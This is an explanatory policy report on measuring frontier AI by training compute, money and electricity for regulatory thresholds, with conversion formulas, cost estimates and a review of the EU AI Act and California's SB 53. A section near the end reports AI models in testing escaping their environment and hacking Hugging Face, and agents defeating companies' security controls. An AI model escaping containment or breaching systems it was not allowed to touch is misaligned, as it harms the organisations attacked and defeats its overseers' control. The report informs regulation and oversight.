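# Measuring frontier AI development by money, energy and training compute

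## What regulators use these measures for

Governments that want to regulate the most advanced artificial intelligence need a way to identify the models and companies involved. Most have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. The money a developer spends and the electricity its computers use tend to grow with training compute. Researchers and lawmakers have suggested both as measures, usually in addition to compute but sometimes in its place. Models among the most capable of their time are generally called frontier models, though legal terms differ. A 2023 US executive order used the term "dual-use foundation models", and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

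*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the state governor's request, describes a legal threshold as a rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds that value under closer scrutiny. Such thresholds are common in other fields of law. US labour law exempts businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping, and the Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely once their assets reach $250 billion. A bank with $249 billion is hardly safer than one with $250 billion, but a fixed value makes it clear which banks the rule covers.

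That certainty is valuable. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that companies unsure whether a rule covers them may comply needlessly, or break the rule by accident and face the consequences. The public then suffers from weaker compliance and more litigation. JOLT Digest (2026) also argues for a bright line over a qualitative test with several parts, but doubts that a count of operations is the right line.

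### Why the number has to come early

Some duties make sense only before a model is finished. A developer has to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft during training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes that a regulator can't reasonably expect a company to have followed rules on training data if the company learns only after release that the rules applied to it.

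Regulators could instead test a model directly, but only once it has been trained, and results from smaller models can mislead. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. But for many tasks only the right answer counts, and a developer looking at the early scores would still not have expected the jump.

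Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that a trigger tied to dangerous behaviour would also reward developers for not investigating it, since a company that never looks for a dangerous property would never become subject to the rule. That would be harmful because the public depends heavily on developers' own research for what it knows about these risks.

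Compute avoids both problems because developers plan its use in advance. According to a recital of the EU AI Act (part of the explanatory text before its articles), training takes so much planning, including allocating computing resources in advance, that providers can know before training ends whether they will exceed the threshold.

### What counts as training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, not the number performed per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which at its peak performs 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week and would need more than half a million weeks to reach 10^26.

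Most estimates cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data, and only for the final run that produces the released model. They leave out trial runs and later refinement such as fine-tuning. By contrast, a recital of the EU AI Act counts the computation used in all methods meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

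Heim and Koessler preferred the narrow count, which covers only pre-training, for three reasons. First, the known statistical relations between compute and performance describe pre-training. Second, fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest general case they knew of. Third, downstream companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and regulators would have to re-measure it each time. The second reason has weakened. A year later, after developers began using reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before answering, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10 to 20% for post-training, and many observers expected the share to rise. The narrow count therefore misses a growing part of the work that makes a model capable.

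Development effort is broader than either count. It includes everything a developer puts into a model or a series of models, such as experiments, data and staff. Counting the operations in a final training run can't capture all of this, but measuring spending could, at least in principle, because salaries, data licences and failed experiments all cost money.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The 10^26 threshold began in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025. The 10^25 threshold came out of the negotiations that produced a political agreement on the EU AI Act on 8 December 2023. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise.

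The American and European thresholds differ tenfold because they had different targets. Heim and Koessler read the American threshold as set above the frontier of the day to catch the next generation of models, and no developer had officially reported a model over it by July 2024. The European threshold was at the frontier. Hacker (2023), in a statement written the day after the Brussels agreement, thought it was too high and could name only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models above 10^25. Google (2023) had already told negotiators that thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers were unsuitable. The European Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for instance because of their reach or the software built around them.

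### Scrutiny first, safeguards later

Compute thresholds such as 10^26 operations rest on three correlations: more training compute goes with lower loss (the error in a model's predictions), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, and nobody in the debate seriously claims that a model becomes dangerous at exactly 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* also warns of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

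Heim and Koessler argue that crossing a training compute threshold should oblige a company to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The test results, rather than the amount of compute, should then determine which safeguards the company must adopt. Some precautions, such as tighter security, can start at the threshold and end if the model turns out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler compare this approach with that of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration and only then carries out a full risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms that reach 45 million monthly users to assess systemic risks.

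Under the EU AI Act, a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

A threshold used as a filter can catch harmless models or miss dangerous ones. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and a round of tests, while a dangerous model below it may get no official scrutiny. Catching too many models is also a problem, since regulators have few technical staff and small firms have few lawyers, but a proposed measure that lets capable models through is worse.

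### Tests for a rival measure

Heim and Koessler gave six reasons for choosing compute. It tracks capability and therefore, roughly, risk. Developers can calculate it easily, know it early, and cannot easily reduce it without weakening the model. Outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets; cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour (one chip working, or reserved, for one hour). It also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and start-ups. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* makes much the same case and adds that compute has a direct technical link to hardware, which could align rules on models with rules on computing infrastructure.

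Turned into questions, these reasons become tests for any other candidate. Heim and Koessler scored eleven metrics in what they called a first-pass ranking, with a seventh column for how often a regulator would need to update the line. Four of the eleven show the trade-off:

| Test | Training compute | Capability evaluations | Number of users | Risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it track risk? | Medium | Medium to high | High for some risks, low for others | High |
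| Is it easy to measure? | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Is it hard to circumvent? | High | Low to medium | High | Medium |
| Is it known early? | Yes | Before deployment, not before development | Sometimes before deployment, not before development | Yes |
| Can outsiders verify it? | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Does it track cost? | High | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
| How often does it need updating? | Medium | Medium | High | Low |

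Compute scores well on practicality but poorly on the first row, which matters most for safety. Its high score for measurement is also open to challenge. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a legal definition would have to settle whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, whether to count a failed stretch of training twice when the developer restarts it, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. US states could answer these questions differently, so the same model might count as a frontier model in one state but not in another.

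Neither money nor energy is among the eleven metrics, and cost appears only as a test that the metrics pass or fail. Compute scores high on that test, which suggests that spending on a training run would share some of compute's link to capability, though the link between spending and capability weakens as the price of an operation keeps falling. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, however, finds monetary cost difficult to calibrate across developers. It concludes that compute may still be the most attractive cost-type measure, provided that regulators do not use it alone. Caputo (2025) suggests that regulators could follow large pre-training runs by tracking the scarce resources they consume, particularly compute and energy, but warns that the era of progress driven by pre-training may be ending. If regulators measure only the pre-training run, that warning applies to electricity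 as much as to operations.

### Models or companies

The rules described so far are model-based, meaning that a property of one model, such as its training compute, triggers them. Entity-based rules depend instead on a property of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour entity-based rules and offer sample wording that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

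One argument for regulating companies above a budget threshold is that some serious risks do not come from any single model. A company could fail to protect an algorithmic secret that a foreign state then steals, or hire someone who sabotages its internal safety systems. Many small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is under the compute threshold. Another argument is that a company's budget changes more slowly than its technology, so legislators would need to revise a budget threshold less often.

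Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections to a spending trigger. The first is that firms could split their spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such structures in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that the tactic would be conspicuous with so few companies at the frontier. The second is that if dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models well behind the frontier, the trigger will miss the companies that make them. They admit they have no very good answer to this.

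*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against general company-level thresholds, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built influential models as a small firm. A headcount threshold would miss such a company and include large corporations that do only a little AI work. This is a stronger objection to headcount and total revenue than to a threshold based only on AI research spending, which would exclude those corporations. A spending threshold would still miss a developer that achieves a great deal with little money.

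A law can also combine model-based and company-based regulation. It might apply once a company trains one model using more than 10^26 FLOP, and then regulate the whole company, including its security and internal governance.

### Capable, dangerous or well-resourced

The best measure depends on what a legislature is trying to find, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends deciding that first. One number has been able to stand in for capable models, dangerous models and well-resourced developers because the three overlap a great deal, but they are not the same. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool very different from large language models, produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours when researchers set it to look for poisons. The 2023 executive order allowed for such differences by setting a separate compute threshold, a thousand times lower, for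 models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Targeting capable models and burdening only large developers can also require different changes to a threshold over time. If chips get cheaper, a model trained with 10^26 operations is as capable as before, so a regulator concerned with capability has no reason to move the threshold. But smaller firms can now afford to cross it, so a regulator who wants to burden only large developers has to raise it. Better algorithms create a sharper conflict. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that, every nine months, algorithmic improvements in language models are worth a doubling of the compute budget. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, a regulator then has to lower it, which brings in still more small developers.

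Compute is a reasonable early proxy for capability as long as someone keeps adjusting the threshold. The EU AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its standard moves as models improve. The Center for Data Innovation would like Congress to develop this standard into a definition based on capabilities themselves. Regulators concerned with danger can't rely on measures of inputs alone and need to rely mainly on tests of the model and evidence of its use. For regulators targeting well-resourced developers, spending is a direct measure of resources and compute is a proxy. Electricity use doesn't directly measure capability, danger or a developer's resources, so the case for using it depends on whether outsiders can observe it more easily than they can count operations or read a company's accounts.

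## How operations, dollars and kilowatt-hours convert into one another

The chip-hour connects training compute to money and electricity. Multiplying chip-hours by the chips' actual speed gives operations, by the price per chip-hour gives dollars, and by the power each chip needs gives kilowatt-hours. These multipliers vary because chips become faster and more efficient, rental prices move with demand, and developers have changed the number formats they train in. A conversion therefore holds only for a particular chip, date and way of training.

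### Two ways to count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two methods of estimating training compute.

The parameter-based method starts from the model. Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, usually a little shorter than a word. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error and costs about twice as much. The total comes to six operations per parameter per token:

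Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Text counts each time the model processes it. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network handles each token, so only the active parameters count.

The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates each token in a text to the others. This computation grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues compared the formula's result of 3.8 × 10^25 operations with a more detailed estimate of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for the same model give 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one text of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the formula gives.

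The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish.

Erben and colleagues applied the hardware-based and parameter-based methods to 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both, and report that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier research that had to guess some of the inputs found differences of up to a factor of two. The results differ partly because the methods cover different work. The hardware-based method includes everything the chips did and can't separate two jobs sharing a chip. The parameter-based method includes only the steps written into its formula, but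 it can assign operations to a particular training technique.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept estimates based on either chip-hours or the parameter formula, and one of their worked examples shows how much the two can differ. For a language model with a billion parameters, the Commission estimated 6.5 × 10^23 operations from 370,000 chip-hours at an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the parameter formula, the model would have to process about 108 trillion tokens to reach that total, three times as many as any other model in the Commission's list. Either the real utilisation was far below 50%, or the chips did a lot of work that the formula leaves out.

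Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method for regulators because it is simple and doesn't require companies to reveal a model's architecture or the size of its dataset. Their suggested guidance, however, uses the harmonic mean of the two methods' results. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. The two methods typically differ by a factor of 1.4, which exceeds that margin, so a model near a threshold could be above it by one method and below it by the other. Heim and Koessler consider such details unimportant as long as training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor of 1.4 equals about three months of growth.

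The choice of which operations to count can matter more than the choice of formula. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and keeps the best ten must count the operations for all 100. It need not count publicly available synthetic data, model evaluations, failed experiments or the training of a larger model that it later distils. Erben and colleagues would exclude the generation of reusable synthetic data because the data could also train a different model. They acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists it among the activities that count towards training compute.

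Bills for chips and electricity include the compute that the legal count excludes. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assumed that the total compute used to develop a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run. Converting a company's total spending or electricity use into operations will therefore usually give a higher figure than the legal count.

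### From chip-hours to dollars and kilowatt-hours

For rented chips, the cost is simple:

Training cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The rental price of a chip depends on how it is measured. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual transactions put an hour on Nvidia's H100, the main training chip of 2023 and 2024, at $2.74 in mid-October 2026. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, or 29% more.

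Many large developers own their chips, and for them Cottier and colleagues calculate an amortised cost, the share of the hardware's value that a training run uses up. They assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips appear, which gives this approximation:

Amortised hardware cost ≈ value of the hardware per chip × 0.32 × chip-hours ÷ 8,760

An hour of use, before electricity, costs the value of the hardware multiplied by 0.32, the yearly rate of continuous depreciation, and divided by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. For hardware worth $40,000 per chip, a round figure for illustration that includes a share of the server and network, this comes to about $1.50 an hour. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on rental prices were about twice as high on average. A law that sets a threshold in dollars therefore has to specify which method applies.

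The conversion to electricity has one more factor:

Energy = chip-hours × power per chip × power usage effectiveness

Power usage effectiveness is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches its computers. A value of 1.2 means that cooling and power distribution add 20%. The power per chip should cover the chip and its share of the server and network. Cottier and colleagues also multiply by the average fraction of its rated power that the hardware draws, a figure that manufacturers' specifications don't always give. The calculations below assume that each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, twice the chip's own rating of 700 watts, and that power usage effectiveness is 1.2. Both are round figures that measurements of real training runs can replace.

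### A published case: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B to check the conversions against each other. The model card reports 30.84 million H100 chip-hours, equal to 78 days on 16,384 chips. Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports speeds of 380 to 430 trillion operations a second per chip at different stages, or 38 to 43% of peak.

At 400 trillion operations a second, 30.84 million chip-hours would produce 4.4 × 10^25 operations. But the chips reached that speed only while training was running. Meta recorded 466 interruptions over one 54-day period, most of them due to hardware faults, and put effective training time at a little over 90%. Allowing for the lost time reduces the total to about 4.0 × 10^25, roughly 5% above Meta's stated training budget of 3.8 × 10^25. That budget corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens under the parameter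 formula.

Dividing the compute budget by the chip-hours gives an average of 35% of peak speed. This figure is more useful than the advertised 41% to a regulator who knows only how many chip-hours a company used, because applying 41% to all the hours would overstate the compute by about 17%.

Renting the same number of chip-hours would cost $62 million at $2 an hour, $85 million at the October 2026 transaction price and $109 million at the median advertised price. Meta trained the model on its own clusters, so none of these figures is what it spent.

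The chips alone, at their rated 700 watts, would use 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh; one GWh is a million kilowatt-hours). With the rest of the server, the network and cooling, the assumptions above give 52 GWh. Divided by the lower figure, Meta's reported emissions of 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent come to about 0.41 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and the ratio is nearly the same for the two smaller models on the card. Meta therefore probably calculated the emissions from chip-hours and rated power rather than measuring electricity use separately. It said openly that it did this for the previous generation of Llama models. The forum thread *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint* quotes a passage from that documentation stating that the calculation leaves out networking, the other parts of the servers and cooling. Including them can more than double a company's energy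 figure.

### A run of 10^26 operations

NVIDIA gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, one chip performs about 396 trillion operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 70 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish it in about 29 days. Erben and colleagues say xAI was the first to reach that size, in July 2024.

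At $2 an hour the run costs $140 million, and with the power assumptions above it uses 118 GWh. The $2 price is out of date, and at the October 2026 transaction price the run costs $192 million. The assumed utilisation is also slightly optimistic for a whole run. At Llama's average of 35%, the run would take 81 million chip-hours. Over the typical range of utilisation, it could take from 140 million chip-hours at 20% to 47 million at 60%.

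Electricity is a small part of the cost. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 118 GWh costs about $9 million. A developer's spending can therefore change a great deal with the price of chips while its electricity use stays the same.

Erben and colleagues cite about $7 million for 10^25 operations. At that rate, 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, half of the $2-an-hour result. Cottier and colleagues found a gap of about the same size between renting chips and owning them.

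Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. Halving it typically doubles the number of operations a chip can perform in a second. In the 8-bit format FP8, the H100's peak rises to 1,979 trillion operations a second. If utilisation stays at 40%, the chip-hours, cost and electricity for 10^26 operations all fall by half.

The legal count of operations doesn't depend on their precision, because the Commission's guidelines treat all operations equally. Erben and colleagues recommend the same rule because models trained with equal numbers of operations perform almost equally well at different precisions. Their comparison is between 32-bit and 16-bit training, so it is weaker evidence about 8-bit training. A regulator using the hardware-based method also has to know the number format, since applying the 16-bit peak speed to an 8-bit run would give only half the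 actual compute.

More radical formats make it harder to define an operation. BitNet, a design for language models, reduces most parameters to about one bit each, so the computer can replace multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues cite energy savings of 8.8 to 38.8 times. They use the energy figures for one version to derive a new formula, with 0.16 in place of 6. But using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations, and the adjustment fits badly with their own rule that every operation counts equally. If such designs became common, some models would fall below an electricity threshold but might still exceed a threshold based on a plain count of operations.

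Nvidia's B200 is one generation newer than the H100. We assume a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second, an 8-bit peak twice as high, and a rated power of 1 kilowatt, which we double to 2 kilowatts, as before, to cover the rest of the server and the network. For the price, we use $8.92 an hour, the early December 2026 figure from the index provider Ornn, as reported in Syzov (2026), *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

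| 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation | Chip-hours | Rental cost in late 2026 | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70 million | $192 million | 118 GWh |
| H100, 8-bit | 35 million | $96 million | 59 GWh |
| B200, 16-bit | 31 million | $275 million | 74 GWh |
| B200, 8-bit | 15 million | $138 million | 37 GWh |

The B200 uses 37% less electricity than the H100 for the same work but costs more to rent per operation. It would need to be about 3.3 times as fast as the H100 to match its rental cost per operation, and on these assumptions it is about 2.3 times as fast. Developers may still prefer the B200 because they want to finish sooner or can't get enough power for older chips. Rental prices are changing quickly, so the October price for the H100 and the December price for the B200 are not strictly comparable.

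Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could check a developer's reported compute by inferring chip-hours from its electricity use. According to the table, a training run that used 118 GWh might have performed 10^26 operations on H100s in 16-bit format, or 3.2 × 10^26 on B200s in 8-bit format. A regulator who didn't know the chip and the format could therefore detect a tenfold understatement but not a twofold one.

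### How fixed thresholds drift

The price of an operation has fallen over several years. Erben and colleagues use a 2023 estimate that operations per dollar grow by a factor of about 1.35 a year, and Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate implies a similar factor of 1.38. Cottier and colleagues' rate describes 32-bit arithmetic and excludes one-time gains from lower precision. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training cuts the cost by as much as about 2.3 years of falling prices.

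Chips' rated speeds and powers give a rough estimate of how fast their energy efficiency has improved. The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020 with a rated power of 400 watts, performs up to 0.78 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs up to 1.4 trillion and, on the assumptions above, the B200 about 2.25 trillion. Nvidia announced the B200 in 2024, so efficiency rose by a factor of about 2.9 in four years, or roughly 1.3 per year. This estimate covers only the chips, at 16-bit precision, but the efficiency of cooling and servers may improve at different rates.

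If both rates continued for five years, three thresholds that now correspond to the same H100 run would move apart:

| Threshold fixed today | Effect after five years |
|---|---|
| $140 million | A developer can perform 4.5 × 10^26 operations before reaching it |
| 10^26 operations | A run that reaches it costs $31 million and uses 32 GWh |
| 118 GWh | A developer can perform 3.7 × 10^26 operations before reaching it |

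Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers smaller and smaller developers. A fixed dollar threshold still excludes them, but it exempts larger training runs each year. A fixed energy threshold behaves much like the dollar threshold, except that the growth in the size of exempt runs depends on chip design rather than market prices.

A regulator who wants to cover only the frontier would have to raise the threshold often, whether it is set in compute, dollars or energy. Erben and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. Even at the lower rate, a fixed compute threshold falls behind the frontier by a factor of four each year. A fixed dollar or energy threshold does slightly better, falling behind by a factor of about three.

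For a regulator concerned with a fixed level of capability, a compute threshold loosens more slowly than an energy or dollar threshold. With algorithmic gains worth a doubling of compute every nine months, the most capable model exempt from a fixed compute threshold improves each year by the equivalent of about a 2.5-fold increase in training compute. More efficient chips raise that factor to about 3.3 for an energy threshold, and cheaper operations raise it to about 3.4 for a dollar threshold. Erben and colleagues list the need to adjust for falling prices as a drawback of cost thresholds, along with disagreement over which costs to include. They consider such thresholds feasible but see little benefit in them, though they acknowledge that falling prices may matter less if the aim is to track the frontier.

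Prices have not fallen steadily, however. The Ornn index that Syzov cites rose 40% in three months, from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour for a B200. Another index, from SemiAnalysis, rose 20% over the same period, from $5.52 to $6.62. At the Ornn prices, a 10^26 run in 16-bit format would have cost $197 million in early September and $275 million in early December. A $200 million threshold would have covered the run only at the December price, although the model would have been the same.

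It is also unclear which way chip rental prices are heading. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden surplus of chips in late 2026, while Ornn and another index provider told TechCrunch that they saw at most a brief dip. The prices of AI services cannot replace a rental index, because *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rental prices and the price of tokens, the unit in which developers sell their models' output, moved in opposite directions during the year.

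A contract's length can affect the price of computing even more than its date. The investment newsletter *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what data centre companies earn from a megawatt of AI capacity. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. The B200 run above needs about seven megawatts of computing equipment for a year, or the equivalent over a shorter time. It would cost around $280 million on short contracts, close to the figure from hourly rental, but only about $70 million to $130 million at the five-year rates. A $200 million threshold based on what developers pay would therefore cover a company that rented its chips for a few months and exempt a larger one that had committed to five years. A law could avoid this by valuing every chip-hour at a standard price, but that would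 in effect make it a threshold in chip-hours.

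## Disclosures and incidents that tested the compute line

A compute threshold identifies frontier models only if the most capable models also take the most compute to train. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave reason to doubt that they do when he said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some at the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 training operations. SB 53, the law California passed in 2025 to regulate frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, so those models fall below it if McCandlish counted operations the way the law does.

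McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and no counting method. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, while most public estimates cover only pre-training, so the same model might be under 10^26 by one count and over it by another. McCandlish also said only "most", so Anthropic's strongest model could be an exception. A model under 10^26 could still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

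Anthropic had made a similar disclosure once before. In March 2025 Willison (2025) reproduced a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. The company had told Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. The cost is consistent with the compute, since $30 million at $2 per H100 chip-hour pays for about 2 × 10^25 operations. Later models could use four times that much compute and remain under 10^26.

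When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point", though not one without risk.

On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave a much higher figure of about 10^27 operations for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That is a hundred times the threshold then under discussion for a federal law. The article gives no method for this estimate.

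Both men could be right, since some leading models may use 10^27 operations while others of similar ability use less than a tenth of that. No single threshold would then separate the frontier from the rest of the field. The two men might also be counting different things, but that probably can't explain the whole gap, since Cottier and colleagues assumed that all the compute used to develop a model is at most four times that of its final run. The two statements also imply very different budgets, because at late 2026 rental prices 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million to $275 million and 10^27 cost ten times as much.

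*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) had warned of the opposite problem, a threshold that covers too many models. It projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 and 165 would exceed 10^25, with more models crossing each threshold every year. A regulator using the 10^26 threshold could supervise 81 models and still miss one of the best. The forecast also bears on Sacks's main objection to 10^25, that smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb. On these numbers, lowering the threshold tenfold would only about double the number of models covered in 2028. The increase would be larger if leading developers kept more of their models below 10^26 than the forecast assumed.

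### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that none of this triggered California's law and that the public learned of the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

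California officials took the same view of the law, finding that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That threshold is separate from the 10^26 compute threshold and depends on what happened and how much harm resulted. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing an earlier, broader bill and signing the narrower one.

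OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Constantin notes that no other major AI company had yet asked for changes to the law.

The Hugging Face incident would not have been reportable under a lower compute threshold, or under one set in dollars or kilowatt-hours, so it is weak evidence against compute as a measure. It strengthens the case for measures that regulators can apply before training ends.

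California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026) cites AI agents that defeated companies' security protocols and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. Newsom also convened four outside experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The California Government Operations Agency consulted them for its November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

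A press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists the main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified ways to shut their models down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI models to design their own more powerful successors.

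None of the listed recommendations mentions training compute. Exactly where a threshold sits would matter less if standards applied to every company. But independent testing is expensive, and if California requires it, someone still has to decide how much each model needs. A small company adapting an existing model for customer service presumably needs less testing than Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Better algorithms and better data

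The reasons compute and capability can diverge predate these disclosures. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and pointed out that neither the American nor the European rules gave a reason for choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over other numbers.

Much of Hooker's evidence consisted of small models that outperformed large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which had 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, more and more large models scored below the best model with under 13 billion parameters.

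These comparisons exaggerate the savings in compute, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. By the formula of six operations per parameter per token, Falcon used about five times as much compute as Llama, although it had more than 22 times as many parameters. That is still a big difference, but both models used well under 10^25 operations, so the comparison doesn't show that a model could reach the frontier on little compute.

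Hooker attributes the gains partly to better data. Removing duplicates and low-value text lets a model learn as much from fewer tokens, which reduces the number of operations. Better optimisation and model designs also improve performance per operation. Hooker also cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

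Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues in a 2025 analysis written with contributors from Google DeepMind that regulators could lower the threshold every year or two if better pre-training algorithms were the only problem. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a better model. Developers have since added other methods. Researchers know much less about how much capability each one adds or how they interact, so it is hard to say what the new threshold should be.

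### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" by training on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the finished text alone. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

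Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run it to produce outputs, and train the student. Most rules count only the student's training. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth, and other leading developers do much the same because small models are cheaper and faster to run. A company might therefore sell a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that gets much of its ability from a teacher trained with 10^27.

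A company that trains its own teacher model exceeds the threshold, even if it never releases that model. A law that regulates the whole company after one large training run would still apply, but a law that regulates only individual large models would not cover the student. If the teacher belongs to someone else, the student's developer may never come near the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that companies can save compute by building directly on existing models.

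### Synthetic data

Developers also train models on text generated by other models. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. Phi-4 is an extreme case because its developers relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, much of it from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

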